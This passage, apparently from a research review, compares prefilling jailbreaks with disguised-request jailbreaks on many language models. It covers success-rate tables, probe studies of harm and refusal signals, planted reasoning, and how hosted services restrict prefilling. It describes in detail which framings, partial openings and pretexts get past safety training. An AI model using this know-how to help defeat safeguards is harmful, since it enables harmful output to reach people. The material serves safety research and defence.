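|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.4% | 92.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8% | 87.9% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 87.2% | 82.8% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
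| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.7% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4% | 65.1% | 85.8% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 45.2% | 76.9% | 51.8% |

On the other four models, combining the attacks succeeded about as often as the calculation predicts for using them separately. The calculation probably overestimates the success rate of separate attacks, because some requests are easier for both attacks, so it could hide a small advantage from combining them.

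The combination worked much better than predicted on Claude. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ReNeLLM alone succeeded on 37.7% of requests and the fixed prefill alone on 12.1%, so separately they could have covered at most 49.8%. The combined attack succeeded on 72.7%, so it must have worked on many requests on which both attacks had failed individually. The combinations with adaptive prefills also exceeded the sum of the separate rates on both Claude models, although the extra revisions may have contributed to those results.

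A filter that stopped plainly harmful answers could explain this pattern. The disguise could have hidden the harm from the filter while the prefill made the model less likely to refuse. Whatever the cause, adding a prefill to a disguise can raise the success rate on Claude by much more than the low success rates for prefills alone suggest.

### The position of the added text

Adaptive prefills contain some of the same persuasion as disguised prompts, so they might succeed because of the added text's content rather than its position in the answer. Researchers could test this by putting similar text in the user's message instead.

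Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a simple, readable phrase placed at the beginning of the model's output worked much better as a jailbreak than adversarial text added to the end of the request. It also worked much better than prompts designed to make the model write a particular opening itself, a method similar to the prefix injection that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023.

These results suggest that an attack's success depends largely on where the phrase is placed. Wording still matters, since success rates differed widely among Struppek and colleagues' 23 strategies, but a good phrase is much less effective when the model can ignore it.

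### Results on smaller open-weight models

Several researchers developing defences have also tested both attacks on small open-weight models before adding any defence. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used HarmBench requests for both attacks. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used HEx-PHI requests for the prefilling attacks and AdvBench requests for the attacks that conceal harmful intent. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

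| Study | Model | Prefill | PAIR | Another disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 84.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% (translation) |
| Zou and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 95.0% | 69.5% | 34.1% (translation) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.5% to 81.5% | 9.0% | 23.0% (nested fiction) |
| Jeung and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.2% | 66.3% | 9.0% (translation) |
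| Jeung and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.1% | 95.0% | 16.4% (translation) |

PAIR adapts to refusals, so it probably had more tries per request than the prefills in these studies. Even so, in both studies of Llama-3-8B, prefilling's success rate was higher than PAIR's by about 60 percentage points or more. Fang and colleagues used different request sets for the two attacks, which weakens their comparison, but Zou and colleagues found a similar gap using one set for both.

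Prefilling's advantage was smaller on Mistral. TAP-Transfer, which reuses prompts that a rewriting attack developed on another model, succeeded on 85.8% of requests, nine points less than prefilling. Mistral gave harmful help on 57.8% of plain requests, compared with 12.4% for Llama-3-8B, so much of any attack's success on Mistral may reflect weak overall safety training.

Llama-3-8B may also be unusually resistant to attacks that conceal harmful intent. In tests by Fang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no defence, PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests and nested fiction on 84.8%. Prefilling's success rate could be 60 percentage points higher than that of concealment attacks on Llama, but little or no higher on Qwen. Many papers about defences use Llama models, which could make prefilling's advantage look larger than it is.

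It is also puzzling that longer prefills worked less well on Llama-3-8B, where the success rate fell from 81.5% with ten harmful tokens to 78.8% with twenty and 68.5% with forty. On Llama-2, Qi and colleagues had found that the rate rose with each longer prefill. A longer prefill may give the model more text to continue but also more evidence that it is producing something harmful, and which effect is stronger could differ between models.

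Separate studies of the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B also favour prefilling, though less strongly. The best single prefill tested by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had a success rate 15 points higher than CodeChameleon had in tests by Mia and colleagues, but the studies used different judges, so the gap is weak evidence that prefilling works better.

#### A reversal on two reasoning models

PAIR's success rate was higher than prefilling's on both reasoning models, by 40 points on one and 77 on the other. Jeung and colleagues chose these models partly because their safety training is weak. Weak training should make both attacks easier, so it doesn't by itself explain why prefilling did so badly.

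The choice of prefill may explain much of it. Jeung and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a general offer of help that did not name the subject of the request. Struppek and colleagues found that general agreement was one of the weaker strategies on large models. They also tested the full set of strategies on models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without prefilling, many of those models gave harmful answers to a large share of plain requests when asked repeatedly, and prefilling often raised the success rate above 90%.

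The low rates in the *SAFEPATH* tests therefore apply to one phrase in one position and don't show that these models resist prefilling. The tests do show that an attacker who tries a single general opening can do much worse than one who keeps revising a disguised request.

### Evidence from 2026

No published study has run both attacks on the leading models of late 2026, partly because Anthropic's interface no longer accepts prefills for its newer models. Recent tests of hosted models have mostly used attacks that conceal harmful intent, while the largest recent tests of prefilling have used open-weight models.

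Disguising a request with simple encoding now rarely works on some of the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 50,000 attempts with h4rm3l, a tool that generates obfuscated prompts, in which at most 0.2% of attempts were confirmed successes. The rewriting attack TAP succeeded 5.0% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1.

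Fable 5.1 also answered more of the adversarial prompts than Fable 5 did (76.4% compared with 56.1%). Among the prompts that each model answered, TAP's success rates were closer, at 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. TAP's higher success rate on Fable 5.1 was therefore largely because the model refused less often. For the persuasion attack PAP, a gap remained even among answered prompts, which *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* interprets as a real loss of resistance.

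Changing the style of a request may still be more effective than encoding it. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) uses a model to rewrite harmful requests with techniques inspired by poetry, philosophy and literary interpretation. It reports high success rates from single messages across several families of leading models. Those results fit the Fable study's conclusion that the remaining weakness lies in how an attacker frames a request rather than how the text is encoded, so a cipher would now be a poor choice to represent all disguises.

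Results on slightly older hosted models fall between these extremes. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall success rate was 22.6% when each answer counted as either a success or a failure. The models appeared more vulnerable on a four-level scale that included partial leaks of harmful information.

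In 2026, Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro tested prefilling on 11 hosted models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the highest rate is far below the 48.7% that the fixed prefill achieved on Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, but the two results come from different model versions and different tests. The GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues had excluded OpenAI's later models for not supporting prefilling. A service can accept text labelled as the model's answer without making the model continue from it.

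By contrast, Yang, Zhao and Li's short fixed prefill succeeded on about 80% of requests with Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, both small open-weight models from 2026. The gap between this figure and TAP's 5% on Fable 5 doesn't measure the difference in effectiveness between the two attacks, because the Fable models are much more capable and have had different safety training. Nobody has published results for the same prefills on the Fable models.

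### Which differences are large enough to trust

Prefilling's lead on Llama-3-8B is the most convincing difference between the two attacks. It is large, appears in two studies, and probably took fewer tries than PAIR was given. Zou and colleagues also found that prefilling beat every disguise they tested on that model, including TAP-Transfer, which had a 17.4% success rate. None of these tests included ReNeLLM or learning-style questions, so a better disguise could narrow the gap.

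The adaptive prefill's lead over ReNeLLM on the Gemini models is much less certain. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, its measured success rate was 87.8%, compared with 76.4% for ReNeLLM. If its true rate was also 76.4%, the judge must have wrongly accepted at least one answer for about half of the remaining requests. A false acceptance rate of about 3% per answer would be enough for that if the attacker made 20 revisions and the judge's errors were independent.

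ReNeLLM's lead on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much larger, but the same problem could affect it because ReNeLLM also retries after a refusal. With 20 tries, a judge that wrongly accepted a little over 4% of ReNeLLM's failed answers could in principle account for the whole 51-point gap, as long as it made no such errors on the prefilled answers. That condition is plausible if many of the prefilled answers contained only a few words. But a judge's errors probably cluster on certain requests, so repeated tries would add fewer false successes than this calculation assumes.

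Other results give some support to the direction of the Claude result. PAIR also succeeded more often than the adaptive prefill on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21.9% to 12.2%, and learning-style questions later worked on nearly every request with Claude 4 Sonnet. But on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the adaptive prefill succeeded more often than PAIR. The evidence suggests that a good disguise worked better than a prefill on these hosted Claude models in 2025, but it doesn't establish how much better.

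Where the fixed prefill scored lower than ReNeLLM, the comparison needs a different adjustment because the prefill attack used only one phrase. On DeepSeek V3, it scored 24 points lower, a gap that a few more prefills might close. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis gained 13 points on Llama-3.1-8B by using three prefills instead of only the best one. More tries probably wouldn't have closed the gap on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where even adaptive prefills succeeded only 12.2% of the time.

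Using several judges would help show which rankings are reliable, but how much the judges disagree depends on the attack. In *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), the success rate of nested fiction on Vicuna-7B ranged from 58% to 96% across five judges, while that of a cipher attack ranged only from 19% to 21%. A 20-point lead could therefore be meaningful in a comparison involving the cipher but not in one involving fiction.

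The choice of judge can even change which disguise attack appears strongest. Nguyen and colleagues compared PAIR and PAP on three small models. Average success rates were 46.0% for PAIR and 6.7% for PAP when scored by their trained classifier, but 20.7% and 52.7% when scored by their rubric judge. A researcher who used only one of these attacks to represent disguise could therefore make prefilling look much stronger or weaker by comparison by changing the judge.

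Methods in the same family can have very different success rates, even when the same judge scores them. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), ReNeLLM had a success rate of 88% on one model, while nested fiction had 0%. Prefills also vary. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that a small change in punctuation greatly increased a prefill's success rate only on Qwen3-8B.

A more reliable comparison would use several strong attacks of each kind, choose them on one set of requests and test them on another, and give each attack the same number of tries. People would also check a sample of the answers for every attack and model. None of the studies of both disguises and prefills met all these conditions, so their results are better for identifying large differences on particular models than for ranking the two kinds of attack overall.

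## Whether the two attacks exploit the same weakness

A model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to recognise the request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Success rates don't show which failure occurred, so researchers have examined what happens inside models during each attack. If concealing intent prevents a model from recognising harm but prefilling doesn't, developers have two problems to solve. If the model recognises the harm under both attacks but answers anyway, one remedy might work against both.

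### What a probe measures

As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the model updates. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers to detect some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. The usual kind multiplies the numbers *h* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

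$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, records the numbers at one position and looks for the weights that best separate the two groups. The weights also define a direction, and moving the model's internal state along it raises or lowers the score.

A high score shows that the information is present, but the information may not affect whether the model refuses. Researchers test this by adding or removing the direction while the model is running and checking whether its behaviour changes.

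*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgement of harm. A jailbreak could therefore suppress a refusal even though the model still recognises the request as harmful.

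### Prefilling leaves the harm signal in place

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested prefilling mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. Prefilling the response with a short, general agreement cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The average harm score from a probe at the end of the request was 0.975 for requests the model answered after the prefill, 0.966 for those it had refused without one, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

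Part of this result is true by construction, as Kwon points out. A model computes each token's internal state only from that token and the ones before it, and a prefill comes after the request, so the state at the end of the request is the same with or without the prefill. The two averages for harmful requests also cover almost the same requests, because the model refused all 100 without the prefill and answered 97 of them with it. The averages could therefore hardly have differed much.

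But nothing guaranteed that small models would have a strong harm signal in the first place. All four of the main models did.

| Model | Refusals, no prefill | Refusals, with prefill | Average harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

The prefill worked less well on two larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Kwon identified refusals by string matching, but also read a sample of the answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 that weren't refusals, 45 contained coherent harmful material.

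The probe responded to more than alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every request in a group of 120 AdvBench requests without such words, and the probe gave them an average harm score of 0.98, the same as for requests that contained them. But Luo and colleagues had found that calm questions greatly reduced refusals, so a successful disguise probably has to change more than the vocabulary.

A weaker prefill gave a better test of whether the harm signal matters. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. In a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted the outcome little better than chance. The harm signal therefore seems to influence whether the model refuses, unless a stronger prefill overrides it, but 70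 requests provide only moderate evidence for this.

### The prefill takes effect in the first few words

Kwon then added the harm direction to the model's internal state at different points in a prefilled answer. Adding it throughout brought refusals back to 41%, and adding it over the first half alone brought them back to 42%. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength.

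The response in this experiment was only 22 tokens long, including the prefill, so the first half consisted of the prefill and about seven more tokens. In a follow-up test, adding the direction to the newly generated tokens but not to the prefill restored at most 3% of refusals. The result is consistent with shallow alignment and narrows down where the failure happens, but it doesn't cover the middle of a full-length answer.

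Some of the restored refusals came from disturbing the model rather than from the harm signal. In a separate run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same strength restored 14% on average. A more selective intervention used the average difference between the model's internal state when it refused and when it complied after a prefill. Adding that difference over the first half restored 74% of refusals on requests that Kwon had not used to calculate it, compared with 0% for a random direction. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

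#### A model without safety training depends on the prefill too

A prefill might work because it switches off a safety mechanism, or simply because language models tend to continue the text they are given. To find out which, Kwon blocked the model from drawing directly on the prefill while it generated the first few tokens. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead blocked other parts of the input that the model relied on about as heavily, the refusal rate was 1%.

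The same test on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B measured harmful content instead of refusals. Blocking the prefill cut the share of harmful answers from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking the prefill cut the share from 68% to 30%, while the control cut it only to 66%.

The base and safety-trained versions of the model therefore depend on the prefill in much the same way, which supports Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's suggestion that the attack relies on ordinary text continuation. Safety training mostly affects what happens when the prefill is blocked. Blocking it made compliant words less likely in both versions, but the safety-trained version shifted 24% of the lost probability to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base version.

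Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters. On the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, blocking the prefill eliminated the harmful content but didn't bring back refusals. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the mechanism could differ in the leading models.

The probe also depended on AdvBench's style. It gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97 but unsafe requests from another set only 0.49. This matters little when comparing the same requests with and without a prefill, but it makes the probe unreliable as a general detector of harm. Yang, Zhao and Li's results on newer models and StrongREJECT requests are consistent with Kwon's, since the harm signal outlasted the refusal signal.

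### Disguises weaken the signal in different ways

Unlike a prefill, a disguise can change the harm signal at the end of the request. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain requests, then tested them on new harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates. With the templates, detection at the last token fell from 95.0% to 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.6% to 86.9% on Mistral-7B and from 95.0% to 63.6% on OLMo3-7B.

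Most of the lost signal seems to have been elsewhere in the prompt. Doda ran the same probes over every token and found that they flagged the harmful request in all 279 missed cases where software could locate the request's original wording. This is weak evidence on its own, because the probes also flagged at least one token in every prompt from a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A classifier that followed how the model's internal state changed across the whole prompt was more selective, catching 90% to 95% of the missed cases and wrongly flagging 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts.

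#### Role-play resembles prefilling

Some role-play attacks state the harmful request openly and surround it with a persona, a scenario and instructions. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four of these attacks on four open-weight models. Average refusal rates fell to 10% or less, from between 41% and 99%.

The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the difference between the model's average internal states for the two groups. If *r* is that difference for plain requests and *δ* is the difference with the role-play added, the share of the original signal that remains is

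$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the role-play left the signal at full strength, and 0 means none of it remained along the original direction. For AdvBench requests that the models stopped refusing, the value in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the model's answer. Even when the model kept refusing, the value at those tokens was only 0.26 to 0.30.

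The models could therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less of that distinction remained where the answer began, which is almost the same place a prefill takes effect. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by adding the missing difference back at the template tokens, and in some settings this worked for every request. However, they had chosen those settings using the same requests, and related edits in a later experiment also made the models refuse many harmless requests. For Gemma, these refusals rose by 87 percentage points. The internal signal they changed evidently affects more than how the models respond to harmful requests.

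#### Code and rewriting can hide the harm itself

Other disguises seem to interfere earlier. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of successful jailbreak prompts. Prompts that gave the model a persona with no restrictions suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. The rewriting attack PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which puts the request inside a programming task, suppressed both signals and left the model in a state close to the one harmless prompts produce. They found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B.

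PAIR's result is odd because the model answered even though the refusal signal was active. A strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal, so these measurements alone can't explain why the attack worked.

The harm signal returned once the model started answering. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, it was strong for the persona and PAIR, and moderate for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues conclude that models detect harmful content while generating it, even after failing to detect harm in the request. By then, though, the harmful text is part of the model's input, so the signal may reflect the answer so far rather than delayed detection of harm in the request.

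A successful disguise leads to much the same situation as a prefill. A harmful answer has begun, the model's internal state contains evidence of the harm, and the model keeps going. With a disguise, however, the model writes the opening itself instead of having the attacker supply it.

In Kwon's exploratory tests, the harm signal remained under role-play and changes of tense but collapsed under heavy encodings (Base64, Morse code and reversed text). The models were small and couldn't decode the text, so the signal may have collapsed only because they didn't understand the request.

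Jailbreaks of models that accept images may involve another internal state. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B produced internal states distinct from those of both harmless and refused requests. The harmful answers often included safety warnings, which suggests that the model had detected the danger in at least some cases.

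### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

If all jailbreaks relied on the same internal change, a probe trained to predict whether some attacks succeed should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. Their probes predicted from the end of the prompt whether the attack would succeed, whereas Kwon's detected whether the request was harmful.

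The probes were more than 80% accurate on attack methods they had been trained on for three of the five open-weight models, and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then trained new probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful attacks. Average accuracy on the omitted attacks ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and probe type, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did best on Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning.

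Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. The features they found did affect behaviour, since average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41% when the researchers pushed models towards the internal states that one type of probe associated with successful attacks.

A probe's poor accuracy on a new attack doesn't prove that the attack works differently. Success rates varied widely between methods, so a probe could have tracked a shared feature but set the wrong threshold for predicting success. The researchers also accept that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't detect. Because they studied attacks made through the prompt, their results are evidence that those attacks differ from one another, not that disguises work differently from prefills.

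### Testing hosted models from the outside

Outside researchers can't run probes on hosted models, but they can see which kinds of attack succeed. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* classifies safety checks by whether they examine the request or the answer, and by whether they examine its wording (literal checks) or its purpose (intent checks), which gives four checkpoints. The study tested these checkpoints with 13 disguises, using 81 harmful requests.

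Some disguises altered letters, split words or used indirect phrasing to avoid a check on the wording of the request. Others gave an innocent reason for asking. The prompts also asked for unusual formats and euphemisms to avoid checks on the answer's wording. They asked how to detect or investigate the harmful activity, or asked about past cases, to avoid checks on the answer's purpose.

A judge model rated each answer from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). In the table, the number before the slash is the share of answers rated 3. The number after it is a weighted rate, which is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum, so partial answers also count.

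| Check that the disguise targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Wording of the request | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

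Changing letters or splitting words gave lower weighted rates than asking plainly on all three models, apparently because the models detected the alteration. An innocent pretext worked much better, though GPT-5 and Claude usually gave only part of the requested help. The models were good at detecting altered harmful words but much worse at detecting a harmful purpose behind an acceptable reason.

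The high rates in the last two rows don't clearly support the prefilling view that protection is weakest once the model starts to answer, because the study didn't test prefilling. The prompts aimed at the answer also gave an innocent reason for the request, so their success reflects both tricks. Asking how to detect a crime also differs from asking how to commit it. The judge was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it may have counted some legitimate safety advice as a leak.

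It is also an assumption that the model has four separate checks. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* presents them as a useful abstraction, since safety training affects every stage at once. A disguise aimed at a check on the answer could instead succeed because the model misread the request, and we could not tell this from the success rate.

### Two points of failure

The evidence fits two weaknesses better than one. A model can fail to recognise harm, or it can recognise harm and fail to act on it. Prefilling exploits the second weakness. Code disguises seem to exploit the first, at least until the answer begins. The weaknesses don't match the two kinds of attack neatly, because role-play that leaves the request visible has more in common with prefilling than with code disguises, even though it works through the user's message.

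The argument for a single weakness is that in both kinds of attack, the model continues a harmful answer after the opening. This doesn't explain why the model itself began the answer when the request was disguised. Even a model that always acted on its harm signal at the end of the prompt could miss a request that produced almost no signal there.

Two points of failure could also help explain why adding a prefill to ReNeLLM worked so well on the Claude models, though an output filter is another possible explanation.

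It is less clear whether prefills differ from one another. Kwon tried six affirmative openings, which left refusal rates between 0% and 37%, but used only one for most of the internal measurements. Struppek and colleagues' strategies included fake citations and fake system messages, which might change how a model interprets the request as well as how it begins the answer. No one has published probe measurements for those strategies.

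The main comparison also combines separate studies that used different probes, models and requests. A direct test would apply role-play, code disguises and several kinds of prefill to the same requests on one model. It would track the harm and refusal signals from the request into the answer, then restore each signal separately. If restoring the harm signal stopped the code disguises but not the prefills, the case for two weaknesses would be much stronger.

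## How access and reasoning change the comparison

The success of prefilling attacks on Llama-3.1-8B depended on how the attacker accessed the model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the model themselves and got harmful help on 90% of requests. When Do tried to prefill the same model through Amazon's Bedrock service, none of 420 attempts succeeded. Bedrock rejected every request that ended in a partly written answer, so the model never received the attack.

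A success rate describes a real risk only where an attacker can deliver the attack. The overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{delivered}) \times P(\text{help} \mid \text{delivered})$$

A request that conceals harmful intent almost always reaches the model unless a filter blocks it. Whether a prefill reaches a hosted model depends on the provider, which can reject all prefills without making the model any better at resisting them.

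### Which hosted services accept prefills

Anthropic's *Release notes* list the withdrawal of prefilling with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic is gradually retiring the older models that still accept prefills. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, and its current prompting guide lists only one model from before the change, Haiku 4.5.

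Ordinary customers can no longer repeat the test on the two Claude models where ReNeLLM beat the adaptive prefill. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026.

When Anthropic still recommended prefilling, Claude supported it only with extended thinking, its reasoning mode, switched off. Reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5 and the Fable models. This may be part of why prefilling disappeared, although the reason Anthropic gives is that newer models rarely need it.

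OpenAI has been more direct about the safety problem. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a developer that the company had no plans to allow prefilling because it was so effective at getting around some of the safety training. The engineer also called prefilling very useful for prompt design. This was a forum comment, not formal policy, but it suggests that at least some people at OpenAI saw prefilling as a way around the model's training.

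In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek compared how several services handle an answer that the user has started. OpenAI's interfaces ignored the supplied text and generated a fresh response. DeepSeek's beta interface continued from it and also let the user write the model's reasoning. Google had withdrawn prefilling for Gemini 3, but Brůna and colleagues could still prefill a Gemini 3 model. Do could also still prefill the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

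Anthropic has since restricted another kind of editing, in which the customer changes what came before the model's reasoning. Its newer models return their reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service then checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before that reasoning have changed. If they have, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning instead. The check applies to new accounts on several models released since September 2026, and to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

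Anthropic introduced this check to stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Without the check, a user could get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it. The check may also make some jailbreaks harder, but Anthropic doesn't present it as a defence against them. It doesn't affect a disguised request sent as the first message, because there is no earlier conversation to edit.

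### Prefilling an answer and planting reasoning

Many current models reason before they answer, which could help them recover from a prefilled opening but could also give an attacker a second place to insert text. Brůna and colleagues tested both possibilities with 100 AdvBench requests on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers sent each request with no prefill, a fixed prefill or a contextual prefill. The fixed prefill was a general offer to help. The contextual prefills came with AdvBench and named the subject of the request. The researchers then repeated all three conditions with planted reasoning, in which an older, uncensored model had written a plan for fulfilling the request. They tried each request once in each of the six conditions.

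| Condition | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed prefill | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Contextual prefill | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Planted reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted reasoning and fixed prefill | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Planted reasoning and contextual prefill | 97% | 76% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash judged every answer, including its own, after the researchers removed the text they had supplied. One researcher rescored 100 DeepSeek answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 92. An error rate of that size could matter when comparing 97% with 99%, but not when comparing 1% with 83%.

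Naming the subject made a large difference on DeepSeek, much as it had in Struppek and colleagues' tests of open-weight models. It barely mattered on Gemini, where the general offer already worked on most requests.

#### Why planted reasoning did nothing by itself

The planted reasoning laid out how to fulfil the harmful request, yet all three models still refused almost every time. Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where the inserted text stopped. The planted reasoning ended with a complete sentence, so a refusal was one of many plausible continuations. The prefills stopped mid-sentence, and the most natural way to finish the sentence was to start giving the harmful answer.

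This would explain why the same plan helped once the researchers added an unfinished opening. However, they didn't measure next-word probabilities, and the conditions differed in more than punctuation, since the planted reasoning was a plan and the prefills were the start of an answer. Testing a prefill that ends with a full stop would help separate the two explanations.

Struppek and colleagues got harmful material by prefilling the reasoning channel. They let the model continue an unfinished line of reasoning and counted harmful content in that reasoning as a success. Brůna and colleagues supplied a finished plan and added a closing sentence meant to discourage further reasoning, so the two results don't contradict each other.

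On Gemini and Claude, the researchers planted the reasoning in the answer, because neither service let users edit a separate reasoning channel. The rise from 78% to 99% on Gemini could therefore come partly from the longer prefill. The DeepSeek results are better evidence that the reasoning channel itself is a weakness, because the researchers could write in it directly. Planted reasoning on DeepSeek raised the success rate by 46 percentage points for the fixed prefill and by 20 for the contextual prefill.

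#### Does reasoning protect a model?

Brůna and colleagues expected models with an editable reasoning channel to resist ordinary prefills better, because they could reconsider before answering. DeepSeek did resist them better than Gemini. With the fixed prefill, DeepSeek began a harmful answer and then stopped on another 22% of requests, compared with only 1% for Gemini. The researchers counted these as partial successes.

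But comparing two models from different companies can't show that reasoning caused the difference. The models had different safety training, and Google's adjustable safety filters are off by default for Gemini 3. A better test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

Prefilling can fail even where a provider allows it, as it did with Claude Haiku 4.5. The service accepted the prefills, but the success rate never exceeded 1%. The highest rate of partial successes was 8%, with planted reasoning and a fixed prefill. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic had listed susceptibility to prefilling among its evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the company was working on the problem before it withdrew the feature.

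The experiment can't show how much of Haiku's resistance came from the model and how much from other protections on Anthropic's service. Li and colleagues had faced the same uncertainty when Claude's prefilled answers stopped after a few words.

Reasoning doesn't reliably protect against disguised requests either, because a model can reason at length about a request and still misjudge its purpose. For example, o1 answered most of Luo and colleagues' learning-style questions.

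### Whether models notice text they did not write

If a model could tell that someone else had written part of its answer, it might discard that part and start again. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this with harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games. Harmful questions would have made the result harder to interpret, because a model might reject a harmful passage without realising that someone had inserted it.

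The researchers began with 1,527 questions and kept those on which a model chose the same option across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that supported or opposed its usual choice into the reasoning, the start of the answer, or an earlier reply in the conversation, depending on the test. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the main analysis.

The study measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether its earlier text included a prefill. It measured resistance by checking whether the model moved away from the inserted opinion, whatever it said about who had written it. Because a model could score well on detection by always denying authorship, the researchers reported balanced accuracy:

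$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{insertions detected} + \text{own text recognised}}{2}$$

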